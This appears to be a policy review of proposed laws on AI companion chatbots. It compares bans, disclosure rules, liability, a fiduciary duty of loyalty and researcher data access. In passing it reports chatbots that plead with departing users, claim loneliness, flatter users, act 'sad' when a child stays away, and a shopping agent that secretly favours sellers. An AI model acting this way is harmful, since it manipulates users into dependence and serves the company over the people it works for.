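*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests changing the kind of warmth AI companions show. A companion could be affectionate without seeming needy, react well when the user mentions friends, and let the relationship end without causing undue distress. This would keep much of what users value, but nobody has yet tested whether it reduces overreliance.

Design is also hard to separate from content. A regulator can check design features such as memory, notifications and daily rewards by inspecting the product. But a rule against a chatbot claiming to be lonely restricts what the product can say, so it is more open to a free-speech challenge. A workable rule would probably limit how often such claims appear across a large set of test conversations, because no company can prevent them entirely.

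### Bans, duties or disclosure?

The groups proposing and opposing these rules have interests of their own. EPIC campaigns for privacy and says individual supporters fund its work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the donors that gave it more than $10,000 in the past year. ITIF's advice would spare chatbot companies some expensive rules. This is a reason to check its arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

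In 2026, legislators in seven states introduced versions of the model bill by EPIC and its partners, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 9619, is also based on it, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*.

| Issue | EPIC and partners' bill, in Winters and colleagues | Public Citizen's model law, in Claypool | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions for minors | Allowed without features that create an unreasonable risk | Banned, except for some prescribed therapy chatbots | Allowed, with parental controls |
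| Age checks | No specific requirement | Required for chatbots with humanlike features | No universal checks; an optional child flag |
| Sycophancy | No specific rule | No excessive praise designed to attach minors | Parents decide |
| Time limits | None | None, though the accompanying report suggests them | Parents decide |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Before the first reply, every hour and whenever a user asks | No general requirement | Opposes relying on notices |
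| Liability | Company pays for injuries even if it took all reasonable care | Fines, and minors can sue | Opposes vague duties of care |

A ban would do the most to keep children from becoming attached to companions, but it would also remove any support children get from them. Claypool recommends a gradual transition for children who already use a companion, because losing it suddenly could endanger them. That is sensible, given the distress users expressed when companies withdrew companions.

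ITIF is right that there is little evidence for time limits, that children can get around them by opening several accounts, and that "addiction" is a poor description of most chatbot use. But a practice can be worth stopping even if it is much less dangerous than cigarettes. ITIF itself objects to companion chatbots that become "sad" when a child doesn't log in every day, although it would leave parents to deal with them through settings.

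Despite their different interests, ITIF and Oduro agree that telling people a chatbot isn't human does little to protect them. Oduro would keep these notices but have them describe the risks and the signs of dependence, and show them during emotionally heavy conversations. Fraser and colleagues think ordinary notices are worthwhile because they are cheap, but far from sufficient.

The liability rule in EPIC and its partners' bill could cover harms that no list of banned features anticipates, including harm to adults. But the bill doesn't define "injury", and victims would still have to prove that the chatbot caused it. A company might also protect itself by making its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings. EPIC doesn't support every strict bill. In testimony to Maryland's Senate, it warned that a bill on companion chatbots was ineffective as drafted and exposed the state to litigation (EPIC,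 2026).

The proposals also differ in how much evidence there is that they would prevent harm.

| Proposal | Supporters | Harm it would interrupt | Evidence that it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users leave without pleading or obstruction | JCOTS, Oduro | Guilt or curiosity keeps people chatting after they say goodbye | Good for time online; none for well-being |
| Less sycophancy by default | JCOTS | Agreement strengthens false beliefs and prolongs quarrels | Good in short experiments; no long trial |
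| No claimed feelings, by default or for minors | JCOTS, Claypool | Simulated needs deepen attachment | Some, from the trial of warmer chatbots, but nobody has tested claimed feelings alone |
| No companions for minors | Claypool | A chatbot replaces friends and family while a child is developing | None on bans; some children may switch to less careful services |
| Break reminders every two hours | JCOTS | Long sessions displace sleep and feed delusional spirals | None published |
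| Hourly notices | Winters and colleagues | Users mistake the chatbot for a person | Weak, because most users already know |
| Liability without fault | Winters and colleagues | Companies save money by leaving risks in place | None yet for chatbots |
| Limits on emotional profiling | Winters and colleagues | Companies exploit a user's low moments | None yet for chatbots |
| Parental controls | ITIF | Children use risky features without a parent's knowledge | Little, and many parents don't use them |

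### A duty of loyalty

Any list of banned features will miss some that companies invent later. Some scholars therefore propose a duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee or lawyer has. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that the law does not currently impose such a duty for conversational AI. The duty would require a chatbot to serve the user's best interests and disclose conflicts of interest, but not to be perfect.

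Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers already owe users this duty as a matter of ethics. A developer controls how the chatbot behaves and what it remembers. Users can't check how the developer uses that control, and they rely on the chatbot more as the months pass. By building a chatbot that seems to care about its users, the developer has in effect promised to act in their interests. The duty therefore falls on whoever controls the chatbot, and it can apply to a general-purpose chatbot someone has used for months as well as to a companion chatbot.

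Lange sees a conflict of loyalty when engagement, retention or satisfaction figures shape how a company trains its chatbot. Suppose a company tests two farewells and finds that one keeps users online six times as long. At present it can use that farewell unless a law forbids the tactic. A loyal company could not choose it just because it kept people chatting. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a similar example from shopping. An AI agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers, even when a lower price is available, is working partly for the platform.

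A company can breach this duty without harming anyone, so a regulator would not have to prove that a chatbot caused a breakdown or a death. It could instead examine what the company measured when it chose one version of the chatbot over another.

ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) objects that the duty is vague, so companies might overreact and restrict access for everyone. Fraser and colleagues want a similar duty, under which companies would take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They accept that companies would demand to know the limits of their liability. They suggest that courts could limit it to what is reasonable and that regulators could write guidance with the industry. But they warn that Britain set out to create a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules. One of the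 three authors has an honorary advisory role with Australia's online safety regulator.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection to an earlier proposal for online platforms. They argued that directors also owe duties to shareholders, so a company that earns money from users' attention would struggle to be loyal to its users.

A duty to act in users' "best interests" could also bring paternalism back. If a lonely man wants a chatbot to be his girlfriend, a loyal company might give him what he asks for or steer him towards other people. A narrower duty not to increase engagement in ways that harm the user would avoid much of this problem.

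Nobody has tested a duty of loyalty on chatbots. Weak evidence suggests that incentives matter. Flourish, the one companion app that never pleaded with departing users, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider more than profit. But Flourish is only one app, and its purpose also differed from the others'.

### Data for independent researchers

Many of these proposals have little evidence behind them, partly because companies hold the data needed to test them. JCOTS calls this "information asymmetry" and sees a warning in the history of social media. Social media companies used their own design research to increase engagement, while the public learned about the harms gradually from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. The lack of conclusive research helped to delay regulation.

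Oduro wants states to create a clear process for independent researchers to access and assess chatbots. Companies would also have to report how often their crisis detectors miss cases or raise false alarms, and how long it takes to connect a user with a person. JCOTS's specific suggestions are more modest and would have companies give state agencies their risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and users' complaints.

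The bill from EPIC and its partners would let users download their own chat logs in a machine-readable form, which would make it easier to donate them to a study, but it does not give researchers access to company data. ITIF wants Congress to fund more research but does not call for requiring companies to give researchers access.

Giving researchers access to data would protect users only indirectly, by showing which safeguards work so that companies and regulators could replace the ones that don't. Transluce, for example, needed special access to check whether consumer apps were safer than the interface for developers. But when access is voluntary, a company can refuse the researchers most likely to find a problem. Studies of conversations that users donate avoid that obstacle, but they include only people who volunteer.

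Privacy is the most serious objection to giving researchers access to chat logs, since a log may contain things the user has told nobody else, and removing the user's name may not hide who wrote it. But many questions don't require real conversations. Researchers could use counts to learn how many crisis alerts were correct, and test accounts to see how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. They would need real logs to study how a delusion develops, but they could use only logs from people who had consented and analyse them on a secure system.

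The results of companies' own product experiments could be especially valuable. When a company tests a feature on a random group of users, it could also ask users with and without the feature about their sleep, loneliness and time with friends. Researchers could then measure the feature's effect on well-being without reading any chats.

ITIF warns that legislators who act before there is enough evidence could destroy real benefits. JCOTS answers that harm will accumulate while legislators wait, so they should address the most extreme harms now and review the law after a year. That review would be much more informative if the state collected figures before the law took effect. It would also need people who could interpret those figures, and JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law effectively.
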